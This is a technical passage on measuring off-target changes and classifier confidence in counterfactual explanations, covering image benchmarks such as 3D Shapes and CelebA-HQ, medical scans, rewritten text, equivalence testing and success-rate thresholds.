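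Weighting cannot create green sevens if the data contains none. Monteiro and colleagues also tested this case, and an unbiased reader found the requested digit in 97.12% of the autoencoder's edits. A reader trained on data without the rare combinations found it in only 53.77%, and resampling raised this to 57.09%. An evaluator who trusted that reader would have concluded that nearly half the edits had failed.

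Monteiro and colleagues argue that biased readers can still rank editing programs, because programs moved by less than one place in the ranking on average. That is reassuring for the data with 1% of random hues, but much less so for the data without them. Without random hues, unbiased readers gave the six programs average ranks between 2.25 and 5.5, while biased readers put all six between 3 and 4. The average shift was small partly because the biased readers barely distinguished the programs.

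### 3D Shapes and photographs of faces

On 3D Shapes, Monteiro and colleagues compared an autoencoder with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network makes images and a second tries to distinguish them from real ones. They trained both on 90% of the images and tested on the rest. After every kind of edit to the autoencoder's images, the readers found the correct value of all six factors 100% of the time. The GAN also kept the three hues correct in at least 99.99% of cases, but it made small errors in the other factors:

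| Edited factor | Orientation correct | Scale correct | Shape correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor hue | 99.90% | 99.37% | 99.30% |
| Wall hue | 99.86% | 99.30% | 99.32% |
| Object hue | 99.91% | 99.29% | 99.16% |
| Orientation | 99.88% | 99.07% | 99.00% |
| Scale | 99.91% | 98.83% | 99.19% |
| Shape | 99.92% | 98.76% | 99.10% |

When the GAN recoloured an object, the scale reader found the wrong scale in 0.71% of the images. The readers made no mistakes on the autoencoder's images, so the GAN's images are the likely cause. But the recolouring may not have caused the errors, because scale errors were about as common after a change to the floor or the wall. The GAN probably distorts every image slightly, since its null edits changed the images by 5.11 on average, compared with 1.62 for the autoencoder. Reader results for null edits would show whether the scale errors occur even when no factor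 is changed.

The six factors completely determine a 3D Shapes image, so a program can draw the right picture from the labels alone, without using the original. This makes the autoencoder's perfect score less impressive, and it also explains why its composition score was still 1.62 after ten null edits. A photograph contains far more than its labels describe, so a program editing one has to carry the rest over from the original.

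Monteiro and colleagues found a clear trade-off when they edited smiles and glasses in CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs. Their program encoded each face in 42 layers, and they could choose how many to keep from the original and generate the rest afresh. The last column of the table gives the smile classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed smiles and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither.

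| Layers kept | Change after null edit | Change after round trip | F1 for smile edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1 | 59.5 | 0.984 |
| 8 | 20.9 | 22.6 | 0.933 |
| 24 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 0.886 |
| 42 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.848 |

Keeping all 42 layers preserved the face best, but the program then failed more often to produce the requested expression. With only one layer kept, it nearly always produced the expression, but the face was largely different. A method can therefore reach a high flip rate by losing the resemblance to the original, so a published success rate means little without the corresponding measure of preservation.

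The smile classifier's F1 score was 0.934 on real photographs, lower than its 0.984 on the edits with one layer kept. The editing program may have drawn unusually obvious smiles, while many real faces are hard to classify. A high effectiveness score means that the classifier's output matches the request, but the edit may still be wrong.

### Whether the scores can rank editing programs

Wu and colleagues call the three measurements "inconclusive" for choosing the best program. A program that always returns the original image is useless, yet it gets the best possible score on two of the three. Since improving effectiveness often worsens the other two, they argue that the measurements identify the best program only when it scores best on all three. They therefore used the measurements only to inspect their program, and ranked it by comparing its images with the true ones.

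The objection is sound. In the CelebA-HQ results, for example, none of the four settings in the table is best on every column. But an evaluator can check whether a program changes the targeted factor and keeps the listed attributes within an acceptable range without finding an overall winner. They can set a minimum for effectiveness, which rules out the program that does nothing, and a maximum for the off-target change in each attribute.

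Later papers often report the parts separately in this way. In 2025, Cao and colleagues reported target-class accuracy alongside the change in each of the six digit measurements. This is useful because accuracy can improve while unintended change increases. For example, a variant of their method that strengthens the features of the target class raised accuracy from 98.7% to 99.1%, but it also raised the average change in thickness from 8.1% to 9.0%. Xia and colleagues tested both reversibility and unintended changes in 2025. The 2026 work on visual foundation models likewise reports its blondness and maleness scores separately.

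### Testing for no change

Even a well-designed comparison leaves the question of how small a measured change has to be before it counts as no change. Here is an invented example. An evaluator recolours the objects in 500 images and makes null edits on 500 other images. The scale reader reports a change after 25 of the real edits, or 5%, and after 15 of the null edits, or 3%. The difference $D$ is 2 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

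$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{500} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{500}} \approx 0.0124$$

or 1.24 points. The 95% confidence interval is $2 \pm 1.96 \times 1.24$, which runs from about −0.4 to 4.4 points.

The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the interval also includes 4 points, which would mean that recolouring changes the scale in one image out of every 25. The evaluator therefore can't conclude either that recolouring changes the scale or that it leaves the scale alone.

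An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference, and with few images it rarely rejects that assumption. If the reader reported a change after 4 of 20 real edits and 1 of 20 null edits, the difference would be 15 percentage points, but the $p$-value would be 0.34. An evaluator who treated "not significant" as a pass could make almost any program pass by testing fewer images.

An equivalence test requires evidence for the claim that nothing changed. The evaluator first chooses a tolerance $\delta$, the largest difference that would not matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least $\delta$ in either direction, and a pass requires rejecting this hypothesis. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the entire 90% confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

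In the example, the 90% interval runs from about 0 to 4 points. The edits fail the test with a tolerance of 2 points but pass with a tolerance of 5, so the evaluator must set the tolerance before seeing the results, ideally by measuring how much a change in scale affects the classifier being explained.

With more images, an edit that has no effect is more likely to pass. If recolouring had no effect and the reader reported a change in 3% of images for both kinds of edit, an evaluator would need about 1,250 edits of each kind for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point tolerance.

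Making both edits on the same images also helps, because it removes the differences between sets of images. Suppose the evaluator had used the same 500 images for both edits, and the reader had reported a change after both edits in 10 images, after only the real edit in 15, and after only the null edit in 5. The totals would still be 25 and 15, but the standard error would fall to 0.89 points and the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. These data would show that recolouring affects the measured scale, but not whether the effect is smaller than 2 points.

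Each attribute on the list needs its own equivalence test. An evaluator can claim that a recolouring preserved the other five factors in 3D Shapes only if all five tests pass. This doesn't require a correction for multiple testing, because each additional test makes the claim harder to establish.

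## Measuring off-target change in photographs, scans and text

The tests on 3D Shapes work because six factors describe each image completely, but no list of attributes fully describes a photograph of a face. A dataset may have labels for hair colour, glasses and smiling, but it won't have labels for the wallpaper pattern or a scar on the chin. If an edit removes the scar, no attribute reader will detect the change.

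To find off-target changes in photographs, medical scans and text, evaluators measure the labeled attributes and add an overall similarity score to catch other changes. Every such score misses some kinds of change, so a good result means little unless the reader knows which kinds.

### Counting changed attributes in faces

A common summary for faces is the mean number of attributes changed, or MNAC. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, give the formula

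$$\text{MNAC} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{a \in A}\mathbf{1}\left[O^a(x') \neq O^a(x)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of original faces, $A$ is the list of attributes, $x'$ is the edited version of $x$, and $O^a$ is a reader that reports whether a face has attribute $a$. The evaluator counts the attributes whose reading changed in each face and averages the counts.

If the list of attributes includes the targeted one, a perfect edit has an MNAC of 1, not 0. The readers' mistakes also add to the score. With 40 attributes, and readers that wrongly report a change in 2% of pairs, MNAC would be 0.8 even if nothing had changed. Measuring MNAC on null edits gives this baseline.

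MNAC also penalizes changes that may be correct. A program that draws a natural smile, with raised cheeks and an open mouth, changes more attributes than one that only bends the lips. In earlier work, Jeanneret and colleagues answered this objection with the correlation difference, or CD. It looks at which attributes change together in the edits, and compares this with how they go together in real photographs. In outline, for a targeted attribute $q$,

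$$\text{CD} = \sum_{a \in A}\left|c^{\text{edit}}_{q,a} - c^{\text{real}}_{q,a}\right|$$

where each $c$ is a correlation between $q$ and another attribute $a$. Lower is better.

Suppose that in real photographs smiling has a correlation of 0.5 with an open mouth and 0 with glasses. A program that changes only the lips produces a correlation of 0 with both, so its correlation difference (CD) is 0.5. A program that also opens the mouth as often as it is open in real smiles has a CD of 0, although its mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) is higher.

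Jeanneret and colleagues compared their own program, TIME, with earlier ones on CelebA-HQ, the set of celebrity photographs. In the results for three of the programs, the two scores disagree about which is best:

| Program | MNAC, smile edits | CD, smile edits | MNAC, age edits | CD, age edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 2.63 | 1.82 | 2.10 | 4.29 |
| ACE | 1.56 | 2.61 | 1.53 | 5.40 |
| TIME | 2.97 | 2.32 | 4.19 | 4.29 |

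ACE changed the fewest attributes in both tasks but had the worst correlation difference in both. TIME changed more than twice as many attributes as ACE in the age edits but had a better correlation difference.

The choice of score depends on which attributes must be preserved. CD suits someone simulating a smile, but an auditor who requires the mouth to stay closed should count an open mouth as an off-target change.

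A worse problem for auditors is that a program can lower its CD by copying accidental correlations. If most of the smiling people in the dataset are women, a program that makes faces slightly more feminine whenever it adds a smile will match the data well. A low CD therefore can't establish that an edit changed only the targeted factor.

### Identity, feature and pixel scores

Evaluators of face edits often use a face recognition network to catch changes that nobody labelled. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists is close to 1 when the network identifies the faces as the same person. Face verification accuracy is the share of edited faces whose similarity to the original is above 0.5.

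That threshold is now too easy to meet. In the smile edits, two variants of ACE had pass rates of 100.0% and 99.9%, but their average similarities were 0.894 and 0.801. This average, called face similarity, can therefore distinguish programs whose pass rates are almost the same.

Both scores are designed to ignore many changes. A network that recognizes the same person in different photographs has to disregard expression, lighting, background and often glasses, so a smile edit that wrongly removes someone's glasses may barely lower the score. Conversely, ageing a face by thirty years can lower the score even when the edit has done exactly what was asked. TIME's verification accuracy was 96.6% for smile edits and 79.3% for age edits, and we can't tell from the score alone how much of that difference comes from the requested ageing.

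For images other than faces, a general-purpose network can replace the face recognizer. The resulting score, $S^3$, uses SimSiam, a network trained on unlabelled images to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, for example with different cropping and colours. A network trained this way may hardly respond to a colour shift or a small change in an object's size, so it is a poor choice for checking whether the red cylinder kept its scale.

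Pixel distance involves no such training and registers any change, but it weighs changes by their area and how much they alter brightness. Suppose an edit removes a pair of glasses that covers 1% of a photograph, changing those pixels by 100 brightness levels out of 255. The average change over the whole photograph is 1 level. Brightening the entire photograph by 2 levels, which nobody would notice, counts as twice as large a change.

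Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, make a similar criticism of editing programs that penalise pixel distance from the original. They argue that the penalty keeps the image as a whole close to the original but still allows local colour shifts, distorted shapes and new attributes. To address this, they split the classifier's internal features into a part that determines the label and a part that only correlates with it, then train a second classifier to predict the label from the correlated part alone. During editing, a penalty keeps the second classifier's output close to its output for the original image.

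The penalty sensibly concentrates on the unwanted changes most likely to happen, but it depends on a person or network correctly deciding which features are irrelevant. Qiao and colleagues give the shape of a traffic sign as an example of an irrelevant feature, yet in most countries stop signs are octagonal so that drivers can recognize them even when they can't read them. Qiao and colleagues also accept that the classifier being explained may rely on such features. If it does, holding them fixed keeps a shortcut out of the counterfactual explanation, and finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons to produce such an explanation.

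With TIME, too, edits that reach the target class more often resemble the original face less, as when Monteiro and colleagues varied how many layers of each face they kept. In a test on 1,000 faces, Jeanneret and colleagues increased the two settings that control the strength of TIME's edits. The flip rate, the share of edited faces that the classifier assigned to the target class, rose from 30.1% to 95.0%, while average face similarity fell from 0.896 to 0.631.

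### Region constraints

One alternative to measuring background changes is to build an editing program that cannot make them. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) show why this is useful in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*. They used an existing program to edit a photograph of a jay so that a classifier would label it a bulbul, another kind of bird. The program altered the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody could tell from the result which change affected the classifier's label.

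A region constraint allows changes only inside a chosen part of the image. Let $R$ be a mask that is 1 for pixels the program may change and 0 elsewhere. The edited image $x'$ must satisfy

$$(1 - R)\odot x' = (1 - R)\odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. Everything outside the mask is then identical to the original, and no measurement is needed to confirm it.

Sobieski and colleagues choose the mask in three ways. The user can draw it, or a segmentation program can outline an object named in words. The third method is automatic. It scores every pixel by its influence on the classifier's output, divides the image into small squares, adds up the scores in each, and keeps the highest-scoring squares until they cover a set share of the image. It uses squares because selecting the highest-scoring pixels individually gives scattered dots.

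In tests that turned zebras into sorrels (reddish-brown horses) and the reverse, an unconstrained program, DVCE, had an $S^3$ similarity of 0.62 and a flip rate of 57.8%, the share of edits that changed the classifier's answer. Sobieski and colleagues' program, which limited edits to about a tenth of the image, reached 0.88 and 94.7%. One version of ACE had a higher similarity of 0.92, but a flip rate of only 47%.

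These similarity scores favor programs that can edit only a masked region, because the pixels outside it are copied from the original and match exactly. If the mask covers a tenth of the image, an average change of 50 brightness levels inside it becomes an average of 5 over the whole image. Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that preserved pixels can skew the evaluation. Reporting the scores for the masked region separately would correct for this.

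The constraint also doesn't preserve attributes inside the mask. If the mask covers the red cylinder, the walls and floor can't change, and the cylinder can't grow beyond the mask. But the program can still shrink the cylinder, or turn it into a ball, and fill the vacated pixels with wall, so scale and shape still need attribute readers. The constraint can even cause an error if the cylinder casts a reddish reflection on the floor outside the mask, because the reflection will stay red when the cylinder turns green.

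Sobieski and colleagues claim that when only the feathers have changed, one can be certain that the new answer depends on the feathers. They are right, because nothing else in the picture is different, but this doesn't show whether the colour, texture or outline of the feathers was responsible.

They also tried masks of random shape, which they matched with images at random. The flip rates were high even then:

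| Region the program could change | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the animal | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Random shape, 10–20% of the image | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Random shape, 20–30% of the image | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

The random masks often missed the pixels that had most influenced the classifier, but the program usually changed the answer anyway. So a successful edit inside a region shows that the region can change the answer, but is much weaker evidence that the classifier based its original answer on that region. In one example, the program got the classifier to label a cat as a tiger by changing only the paws, and again by changing only the snout.

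A region constraint is most useful when the preserved attributes mostly concern the surroundings. It helps little when the targeted factor is spread over the whole image, such as a person's age or the density of tissue in a scan.

### Attribute amplification

Some off-target changes exaggerate an attribute's existing value rather than switch it to another. For example, a smile edit on a man's face may make him look more masculine, with a heavier jaw and thicker brows. An attribute classifier that outputs only "male" or "female" gives the same label before and after, so the edit passes the check. Xia and colleagues call this exaggeration attribute amplification, and they trace one cause to the way diffusion models strengthen an edit.

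A diffusion model makes an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step it predicts the noise twice, once using a description $c$ of the desired image and once without any description, written $\varnothing$. Ordinary guidance exaggerates the difference between the two predictions by a weight $\omega$:

$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \omega\left[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\right]$$

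With $\omega = 1$ the model follows the description, and larger values make the requested change more visible. But larger values also amplify the attributes that should stay the same, because the description includes them. If $c$ stands for "smiling, male, young" and only the smile is new, a weight of 2.5 pushes the image 2.5 times as hard towards all three.

The factored version splits the description into groups and gives each its own weight:

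$$\epsilon_{\text{factored}} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \sum_{m}\omega_m\left[\epsilon(c^{(m)}) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\right]$$

where $c^{(m)}$ keeps the attributes in group $m$ and blanks out the others. For a smile edit, one group holds the smile and anything it affects, with a high weight. The other holds sex and age, with a low one. If there is only one group, the formula reduces to ordinary guidance. Splitting is justified when the groups are independent of each other given the partly noisy image, so strongly entangled attributes belong in the same group.

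To detect amplification, Xia and colleagues measure how easily a classifier can read each attribute from the edited images. Their metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the attribute than to a random image without it. An AUC of 50% means guessing, and 100% means perfect separation. They report how many points the AUC changes when they strengthen the edit beyond $\omega = 1$. If the AUC for sex rises during a smile edit, the edit has unintentionally made the men more recognizable as men, or the women as women.

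In smile edits on CelebA-HQ, the semantic-abduction method, which sometimes removed hair or glasses, raised the AUC for smiling by 12.9 points and the AUC for sex by 3.0 at a strong setting. Factored guidance raised the AUC for smiling by 13.1 points and lowered the AUC for sex by 1.5. The unwanted change was half as large, but it made sex slightly harder to classify.

The difference was much larger on chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset. When the edit targeted the patient's sex, ordinary guidance changed the off-target AUC by 10.7 points, and two earlier programs changed it by 9.0 and 5.7. Factored guidance changed it by 0.6 while raising the target's AUC by 7.6. When the edit targeted pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), factored guidance raised the target's AUC by 18.8 points and again changed the off-target AUC by 0.6.

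Some mammograms contain circular markers placed on the skin. Under ordinary guidance, an edit meant to change only the density of the breast tissue also made more of these circles visible. A classifier that had learned to use the markers might change its prediction because of the new circles, and a doctor comparing the original and edited images would probably attribute that change to the tissue.

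The measure starts from the edit at $\omega = 1$ rather than from the original image, so it leaves out any off-target change that the weakest edit already makes. It also describes a whole set of images, so an exaggeration in one face can offset a softening in another. An evaluator can correct both problems by recording the reader's score for each original image and its edited version, then reporting the average size of the difference along with its direction. A null edit at the same strength is a good control because it is meant to change nothing but still strengthens every attribute.

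Xia and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error. For faces and X-rays, they treated the attributes in the experiment as independent, which made it easy to classify any unrequested change as an error.

### Rewrites of rewrites

Text cannot be aligned pixel by pixel as images can. A language model that rewrites a passage to change one property usually changes others too. When asked to make a complaint more polite, it may also lengthen the complaint, correct the spelling and replace blunt words with vague ones. If a classifier then gives a different answer, the cause could be the politeness, the length or the spelling.

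A program can count words exactly and spelling errors almost exactly. Judging tone, formality and clarity takes a trained reader, which brings the usual problems of human judgment. But no one can list every change a rewriting model tends to make, so it helps to design the comparison to cancel those changes out.

RATE is a method for studying reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. It rewrites each text to change the property of interest, then rewrites the result to change the property back. It compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. Both rewrites have been through the rewriting model, so both should contain the off-target changes it tends to make.

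For example, suppose a reward model gives every answer 1 point, plus 0.9 if the answer is cheerful and 0.7 if it has no spelling errors. The original answer is cheerful and badly spelled, and the rewriting model always corrects spelling.

| Text | Cheerful | Well spelled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | 1.9 |
| Rewrite, made neutral | No | Yes | 1.7 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite, made cheerful again | Yes | Yes | 2.6 |

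Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that cheerfulness has an effect of only 0.2 points, because the corrected spelling offsets most of it. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, $2.6 - 1.7 = 0.9$.

With double rewriting, the final text may differ a lot from the original without causing a problem, unlike in the round-trip test for image editors. Double rewriting also avoids the weakness of null edits, since a model asked to make a cheerful text cheerful may return it almost unchanged, including its spelling errors.

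Double rewriting removes only the off-target changes that are the same in both directions. If the model adds 20 words whenever it makes a text cheerful and cuts 20 whenever it makes one neutral, the two rewrites differ in length as well as cheerfulness. A reward model that scores long answers higher will then seem to reward cheerfulness. The evaluator still has to compare the length and other listed properties of the two rewrites.

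A stricter comparison uses correct edits written by hand. CEBaB is a collection of restaurant reviews that people edited to change the opinion of one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise). People also labelled the opinion of each aspect, so an evaluator can check whether an edit about the food also changed the opinion of the service. The human edits serve as a reference set, roughly as the matching images in 3D Shapes do. An evaluator can give a rewriting model the same review and request, then compare how much its version and the human edit change the length and the other three aspects.

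Human edits give a looser match than 3D Shapes, where only one image is correct. Two people asked to make a review critical of the food will write different sentences, and both can be right. A rewriting model can therefore differ from the human edit without being wrong, but it probably has a problem if it changes the opinion of the service far more often than the human editors did.

### Edit distance

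The usual general measure of change in text is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) used it in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* to study language models that write counterfactuals for their own answers. The paper reports the distance as a percentage of the longer text's length, so 0 means identical and 100 means completely different.

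One of their datasets, DiscrimEval, describes decisions such as whether a person should receive a loan. Three models each produced counterfactuals that changed the model's own answer to the requested one 84% of the time, with average edit distances of 14, 23 and 30. By flip rate alone, the three would look equally good, although one rewrote about twice as much text as another.

A smaller distance doesn't mean that fewer attributes changed. The people in these DiscrimEval texts are all 20 years old, and changing 20 to 60 takes one substitution. Paraphrasing a sentence can take dozens without changing any facts.

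One example from the same study is a mathematics problem in which a care package starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans and weighs 16 pounds after several additions. The researchers asked a model to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The model changed only "2 pounds" to "3 pounds". The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26 when it solved it.

The way evaluators report edit distance can also mislead. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues averaged it only over counterfactuals that produced the requested answer. On the mathematics problems, none of one model's counterfactuals did so, and the results list its distance as 0, which a reader could mistake for the best score. Dividing by length also makes the same edit look smaller when the text contains a long passage of unchanged background.

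In one version of the test, telling the model to identify the parts of the text that had led to its answer and then change only those parts had mixed results. For Llama-3.3-70B on DiscrimEval, the average distance fell from 30 to 11, but the share of successful counterfactuals also fell, from 90% to 47%. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the same instruction raised the model's distance from 38 to 77.

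Edit distance is a reasonable way to detect wholesale rewriting. It can't replace checking the listed attributes, and it is close to useless for short factual changes.

### Auditing general-purpose image editors

Newer studies often give a general-purpose image editor a written instruction, such as "remove the backpack". These editors work on nearly any photograph, including those with no attribute labels. The evaluator then has to confirm that the editor made the requested change and no others.

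*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used this approach to test models that answer questions about pictures. One model chose a small object in each photograph, and an image editor removed it. Two automatic filters then compared each original with its edited version. The first rejected the pair if more than 20% of the pixels had changed. The second outlined the named object and rejected the pair if less than half of the changed pixels lay inside the outline. Together, the filters limited changes outside the object to 10% of the image.

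2,841 of 8,000 candidates from one dataset and 2,466 of 6,000 from the other survived the whole process. People then examined 141 random examples and found that 124 (88%) had both a correct edit and a correct description of it. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from 82% to 92%. If 88% holds for all 5,307 surviving pairs, about 640 are faulty.

In a second audit, three people independently assessed 60 pairs without knowing how the models had answered. They judged that the editor had removed the intended object in 93.3% of the 180 judgements, and that the question still made sense for the edited picture in 86.1%. The 180 judgements cover only 60 pairs, so these rates are less precise than the number of judgements suggests.

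The same study ran a null edit on 500 photographs by telling the editor to preserve the picture. It measured how far the tested model's answer probabilities moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model answered before explaining, the average shift was 0.035 for null edits and 0.096 for removals. When it reasoned step by step before answering, the averages were 0.079 and 0.138.

Removing an object clearly had an effect beyond the editor's general damage to the picture. But in the step-by-step condition, the null edit alone shifted the probabilities more than half as much as the removal. A single removal that moves the probabilities by 0.08 is therefore weak evidence that the object mattered, since passing the picture through the editor moves them about that far on average.

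Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, built a more detailed automatic check into what they call explanation-driven counterfactual testing. They ask a model to explain its answer, edit the things that the explanation mentions, and ask again. Before they count a result, a program verifies the edit:

1. A language model reads the instruction and identifies the target object and whether the edit adds, removes or modifies it.
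2. A detector finds the object, and a segmentation program outlines it. For an addition they use the edited image, because the object doesn't exist in the original.
3. The program widens the outline slightly to give the mask $M$, and lines up the edited image with the original in case the whole picture has shifted.
4. It marks a pixel as changed if the colours and edges there differ enough, or if the local structure does.
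5. It computes the share of changed pixels inside the mask, $r_{\text{in}}$, and outside it, $r_{\text{out}}$.

The edit passes if

$$r_{\text{in}} > 0.10 \quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{out}} < 0.30$$

If an edit fails, the program tries once more, which rescues about 20% of the failures. Ding and colleagues exclude the rest.

The limit on change outside the mask is loose. If the object covers a tenth of the picture, an edit can change almost 27% of the whole picture outside the object and still pass. The alignment step could also hide an error, because it warps the edited image to fit the original and may move a displaced object back before the program checks for differences.

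Two people independently judged 128 of these edits. The program's verdict matched one person's in 115 cases and the other's in 122, while the two people agreed with each other in 111. Ding and colleagues conclude that the program is a reliable substitute for human judgement. These figures are less impressive than they seem, because most of the edits were good. One person accepted at least 100 of the edits and the other at least 112, so a program that approved every edit would have matched them at least that often. An evaluator needs to know how many of the bad edits the program caught, and the agreement rates don't show this.

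Both automatic checks compare where pixels changed, but they don't detect what changed inside the outline. This matters most for edits like the red cylinder. The study that removed objects also made a small set of colour changes, in which the object was supposed to keep its shape and position, and applied the same two filters. A recolouring that also shrinks the object or alters its shape changes nearly the same pixels as a correct one, so the filters accept both, and a person still has to measure the scale and shape or inspect the image.

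### Which measure to use

The choice of measure depends on the data and on which attributes the evaluator can assess reliably. Most evaluations need more than one of the measures in this table.

| Data | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Faces with attribute readers | Change in each attribute's score, compared with null edits; MNAC as a summary | Anything without a label |
| Faces, when simulating a real change | Correlation difference, beside the scores for each attribute | Accidental correlations copied from the data |
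| Faces, for unlabelled changes | Average face similarity, reported with the flip rate | Expression, glasses, background |
| Scenes with one object to edit | Region constraint, or pixel change outside a mask, with attribute readers for the object itself | Unlabelled changes inside the mask |
| Medical scans | Change in how easily a classifier reads each off-target attribute, measured from the original scan | Anatomy and markers without a label |
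| Text rewritten to change one property | Double rewriting, with the length and tone of both rewrites | Habits that depend on the direction of the rewrite |
| Text with human edits for reference | Comparison with the human edit of the same text | Little, but it can reject good edits that differ from the human one |
| Any text | Edit distance, to detect wholesale rewriting | Short edits that change important facts |
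| Photographs edited by written instruction | Mask checks, null edits and a human audit of a random sample | Changes in scale or shape inside the mask, and faulty edits outside the audited sample |

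## Running the softmax-confidence test

An edit can preserve every listed attribute and still fail to change the classifier's prediction. The softmax-confidence test measures how much the edit changed the classifier's output. It needs only the images and the classifier being explained, but the result depends heavily on which edits the evaluator counts and how high a target probability they require.

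### The procedure

1. Choose the original images and the target class before making any edits. Leave out images that the classifier already assigns to the target class.
2. Record the target probability of every original image.
3. Make the edits, save them as people will see them, and run the classifier on the saved files.
4. Record each edited image's target probability and whether the target class came out on top.
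5. Keep every attempt in the results, including those that produced no usable image.
6. Run the classifier on real images of the target class that it didn't see in training.
7. Report the flip rate, and show the target probabilities of the edited and the real images side by side.

Evaluators should test the saved file because rounding the pixel values or compressing the image can undo an edit that only narrowly flipped the classifier's prediction. Some editing methods can also undo the flip in a later step. The method in *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2022) first raises the probability of the target class without regard to realism, then adjusts the result to look more like real data. A target probability recorded before that adjustment could be too high for the final image.

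Here is an invented result for 200 attempts to turn red objects green, beside 200 real green objects.

| Target probability | Edited images | Real green objects |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 36 | 2 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 22 | 8 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 84 | 30 |
| Above 0.95 | 58 | 160 |

Suppose green was the top class in 168 of the edited images, including the 164 where it scored above 0.50 and 4 where it scored lower. The flip rate is then 84%, which is high, but only 29% of the edits scored above 0.95, compared with 80% of the real green objects. Most of the edits therefore scored lower than green objects normally do.

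The average target probability would be a poor substitute for the table. An average of 0.75 could mean that every edit scored 0.75, or that half scored 0.99 and half barely flipped at 0.51.

On 3D Shapes, the evaluator can compare more closely by running the classifier on the matching dataset image. If the edited cylinder scores 0.93 and the true green cylinder scores 0.99, the shortfall comes from the editing program. If both score 0.93, the classifier has lower confidence on that cylinder even without the edit.

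### Counting failed edits

Many editing programs search for a counterfactual step by step and stop after a fixed number of steps. For example, *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) edits recordings of machine vibrations until a fault classifier's output is within 0.05 of a requested probability or the search has taken 300 steps. A search that reaches the step limit without meeting its target is a failed edit and belongs in the denominator of the flip rate.

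If the program saved its last candidate, the evaluator can record that candidate's target probability. If it saved nothing, the evaluator can reasonably use the original image's target probability, since nothing changed. Suppose 14 of the 200 attempts above produced no image. Dropping them would raise the flip rate from 84% to 90%, even though the edits would be no better.

Software can make it easy to overstate the success rate by removing failed counterfactuals before calculating it. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) demonstrate their R package, *counterfactuals*, on a loan applicant whose probability of being a good credit risk was 0.382. They asked for counterfactuals with a probability of at least 0.6. The package returned 82, but only 40 were in that range. It also has a function that removes the other 42, and anyone who calculated the success rate after using it would get 100%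 instead of 49%.

The package also measures how far each result is from the requested range. A counterfactual at 0.58 misses by 0.02 and one at 0.40 misses by 0.20, so the evaluator can separate near misses from edits that hardly worked.

### Choosing a threshold

The lowest possible threshold requires only that the classifier's answer flips. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, explain bird classifiers by replacing parts of one photograph's internal features with parts from photographs of another species. They make one replacement at a time and stop as soon as the answer flips. Because every finished edit flips the answer, they report the number of replacements instead of the flip rate.

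An edit that stops there may be almost exactly on the decision boundary, where two classes tie. With $K$ classes, the winning class only needs a probability just above $1/K$, which is 0.005 for the 200 species in one of the bird datasets. At such a low value, a slight blur might change the prediction back.

A demand for near-certainty causes the opposite problem. Suppose a classifier has four classes and the three losing classes have equal logits. To reach a target probability $p$, the target class's logit must exceed the others by

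$$\ln\frac{3p}{1-p}$$

| Target probability | Required lead over the other logits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 5.7 |
| 0.999 | 8.0 |

Raising the confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a slightly larger increase in the lead than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, and the editing program has to change the picture further to produce that increase. Once the red cylinder is as green as it can be, only off-target changes are left, such as enlarging the cylinder or tinting the wall. TIME's stronger settings showed this trade-off in faces, raising the flip rate but lowering the similarity to the original person.

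In Dandl and colleagues' example, an applicant had asked for a loan of 12,680. Cutting the amount by 5,220 raised the probability of being a good risk to 0.678, and cutting it by 6,245 raised it to 0.704. The applicant would therefore have to give up another 1,025 of the loan to raise the probability by 0.026.

Tools handle the choice differently. In Dandl and colleagues' package, the user sets a probability range, such as 0.6 to 1. In Alibi, a Python library of explanation methods, the user sets a target probability and a tolerance. According to Alibi's *Counterfactual Instances*, the defaults are 1.0 and 0.05, so the program accepts only edits that score at least 0.95. If the user lowers the target to 0.7 and keeps the tolerance, the program accepts only edits that score between 0.65 and 0.75, and rejects one that scores 0.9.

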